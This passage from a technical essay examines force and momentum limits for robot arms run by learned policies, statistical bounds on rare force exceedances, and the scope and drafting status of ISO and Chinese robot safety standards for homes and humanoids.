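If the robot's speed is limited to 0.34 m/s and its momentum to 3 kg·m/s, the force on a trapped hand never exceeds about 277 N, whatever the policy commands. The nearly outstretched arm in the earlier example has an effective mass of 20 kg, so the momentum limit slows it to 0.15 m/s.

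Real arms have exceeded the model's predictions by more than 50%, so the integrator would still have to measure impacts at these limits in the worst postures and lower the limits until the arm passed. These tests would validate the arm for any motion within the limits, regardless of the policy's force score. The score would matter mainly for productivity, because a rough policy would trigger more stops. *Robotic Foundation Models for Industrial Control* (2026) reports that overly cautious stops are already a concern in industry.

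These limits work well for a blunt arm but leave several hazards uncovered:

- **Tools.** A force limit of 140 N is too high for a narrow edge. With a contact area of 0.25 cm², it allows 560 N/cm², above the standard's pressing limit for every part of the body.
- **Held objects.** Extra weight is easy to allow for. If the 9 kg arm may pick up another 2 kg, the speed limit for a short impact on a trapped hand falls only from 0.34 to 0.31 m/s. The object's shape, temperature and contents are harder to allow for.
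- **Clamping.** To keep the force on a trapped face below 65 N, the 9 kg arm would have to move at no more than 0.08 m/s, so a half-metre reach would take over six seconds. The arm's limits also don't control how hard a separately powered gripper squeezes a finger.

A robot could move faster when nobody is near, but it would then need to detect people reliably. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, point out that AI perception is probabilistic, while industrial standards require deterministic behaviour. Their prototype runs the safety checks on two independent channels, which they present as a path towards performance level d. This protects against one channel failing, but both may overlook the same hand if they use the same perception model.

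A force limit also can't prevent harm that doesn't depend on force. *Physical AI* gives the example of a robot that mixes incompatible cleaning agents, which it could do with very little force.

There is also a case for making the policy itself gentle. In *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) warn that if the policy keeps proposing unsafe motions, a filter may intervene abruptly or find no safe action left. They recommend building safety into the policy early. Developers can use a force score to find rough behaviour before the safety functions have to deal with it.

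### What a run without exceedances proves

Suppose a policy finishes a test without exceeding the force limit once. If it exceeds the limit in a share $p$ of all rollouts, the chance of seeing no exceedance in $n$ independent rollouts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this chance to 5% gives the 95% upper bound on the rate:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The table converts the bound into an hourly rate for rollouts of 13 seconds, the average length of a $\pi_{0.5}$ episode on SafeLIBERO.

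| Rollouts without an exceedance | Upper bound per rollout | Upper bound per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 17 |
| 360 | 0.8% | 2.3 |
| 800 | 0.4% | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.3 |

Even 3,000 rollouts without an exceedance amount to less than 11 hours of operation, and they cannot rule out a rate of two exceedances per eight-hour shift. A single exceedance among them would raise the upper bound on the exceedance rate to about 0.16% of rollouts.

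The calculation assumes that the rollouts are independent, but they often aren't. Mulkana and colleagues recorded 360 real handovers without exceeding their 50 N target, which gives an upper bound of 0.8% on the exceedance rate. But only 12 people took part, so if the force depended mainly on the person, the effective sample would be 12, and up to 22% of people might experience an exceedance. Likewise, 3,000 rollouts might consist of 50 runs on each of 60 tasks. If each task either always or never produced an exceedance, a test with no exceedances would show only that fewer than about 5% of similar tasks produce one.

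Safety functions are expected to be reliable enough that showing the same for a policy would take about 340 years on one arm. A researcher would need three million hours of testing without exceeding the contact force limits to show with 95% confidence that exceedances occur less than once per million hours. Ten thousand simulations running in parallel at real-time speed could cover this in under two weeks, but the simulator's errors would then matter far more than the sample size.

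Running more rollouts also provides no evidence about conditions that the test leaves out. Pagliarani and colleagues recommend testing robots with poor sensor data, hidden objects and situations outside the training data, and reporting rare and extreme behaviour separately. They argue that one unexplained lunge or force spike may outweigh many normal trials. They also want safety claims to name the intended users, task and environment, the permitted types of contact, and any training or protective equipment assumed.

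### Why an empty kitchen cannot show the rate of harm

Even a perfectly measured rate of exceedances in scenes without people is not a rate of harm to people. If a robot makes $n$ movements an hour, the number of harmful contacts per hour is roughly

$$H = n\,P(\text{person in the way})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{person in the way})$$

Rollouts without people measure neither probability. Suppose a policy presses too hard on a kitchen counter ten times an hour, and neither the robot nor the person reacts when a hand is underneath. If a hand is there in one press out of 1,000, the robot presses too hard on a hand about once every 100 hours. If a hand is there in one press out of 100,000, this happens about once every 10,000 hours. The force log from an empty kitchen would be the same in both cases.

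People also change what the robot does. A policy may stop when it sees a hand, or it may behave erratically because its training demonstrations included no hands. The person may pull away or reach in to help. Zanella and colleagues therefore treat safety as a property of the whole interaction, including the environment, the task and human actions. Their example is someone who suddenly runs into a robot that is standing still and behaving correctly.

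A score from an empty scene is most misleading for fast movements through open space. An arm that swings quickly across the room and touches nothing has zero contact force, so it gets a perfect score under any force limit, even though the same swing could hit a person standing there.

### Homes are outside the standard's scope

Many learned policies are meant for places that the ISO standard does not cover. It excludes household consumer products, service robots that the public can access, and healthcare. It also excludes the hazards that arise when the public or non-working adults have access to an industrial robot.

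The kitchen robot in RoboCasa365 is therefore outside the standard's scope. Moving it to a staff-only factory kitchen would not bring it fully into scope, because the standard also excludes hazards from food processing and from the movement of a robot on a mobile platform.

The exclusions have legal consequences in Europe. ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), the Slovak edition of the standard, limits the presumption of conformity with the Machinery Directive to the standard's scope and binding clauses. The maker of a home robot therefore cannot rely on this presumption, even if the robot meets every body-region limit.

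Researchers may still use the limits. ISO says in its description of the older ISO/TS 15066 that the specification does not apply to non-industrial robots, but that its safety principles can be useful elsewhere. Limiting force by body region works quite well as a principle for homes, but the specific numbers are less suitable because they come from healthy adults, and a home may contain a toddler or a frail older person.

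The gap is becoming more urgent as companies develop robots for places where people live and work. Pagliarani and colleagues name Tesla, Figure, Sunday Robotics and 1X among these companies. The existing standard for personal-care robots, ISO 13482, dates from 2014.

### Standards in preparation

Several new standards may change the limits or extend them to other robots. The table gives their latest status from official pages dated April to June 2026.

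| Document | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 15066-1 | Biomechanical limits for contact with robots and machine parts | Approved work item, begun in June 2025 |
| ISO/TR 21260 | Limits for contact with moving machine parts | Unpublished, returned to the committee after a vote in 2025 |
| ISO 13482, second edition | Service robots for personal and professional use | Final draft in the approval phase |
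| ISO 25785-1 | Industrial mobile robots that must balance actively | Committee draft under consultation |
| ISO 25874 | Safety requirements common to service and industrial robots | Working draft |

ISO 15066-1, the revision of the limits themselves, is at the earliest stage of the five. Its planned title covers both robots and moving machine parts, so it may combine limits that different committees now set.

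A benchmark based on the draft of TR 21260 would have to report how often a robot touches each person as well as how hard, because the draft's limits depend on how often contact occurs. ISO (2025) allows the higher limits, 120 N for an impact and 43 N for sustained contact, only if a person experiences such contact no more than once a day. The draft covers only adults and excludes sharp edges and any contact above the shoulders, so it would not help with a robot that feeds someone.

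The new edition of ISO 13482 matters most for homes. According to ISO, its requirements take into account the conditions of physical contact between people and robots. ISO's project record shows that the committee registered the final draft on 24 July 2025. The draft was still awaiting approval in June 2026. ISO is also preparing common requirements in ISO 25874, but that standard's draft scope excludes robots that ISO 10218 or ISO 13482 already covers.

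Cutting the power is a common last resort for stopping a fixed arm, but it could make a two-legged humanoid fall on someone. The draft standard ISO 25785-1 covers robots that could become unstable without power. It applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, and a separate second part will deal with how integrators install these robots.

China is planning its own rules for humanoids. According to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026), the industry ministry published a draft guideline in August that calls for at least 100 key standards by 2028, including methods for testing and grading what the robots can do. 周 and 张 (2026) report in *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* that on 2 December the ministry announced a consultation on plans for mandatory national standards. One would cover mechanical safety. Another, on ethical design for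 robots in settings such as home care and childcare, would require a user's active confirmation before intimate physical contact. The consultation runs from 3 to 9 December and concerns the plans for these standards, so the announcement gives no force limits.
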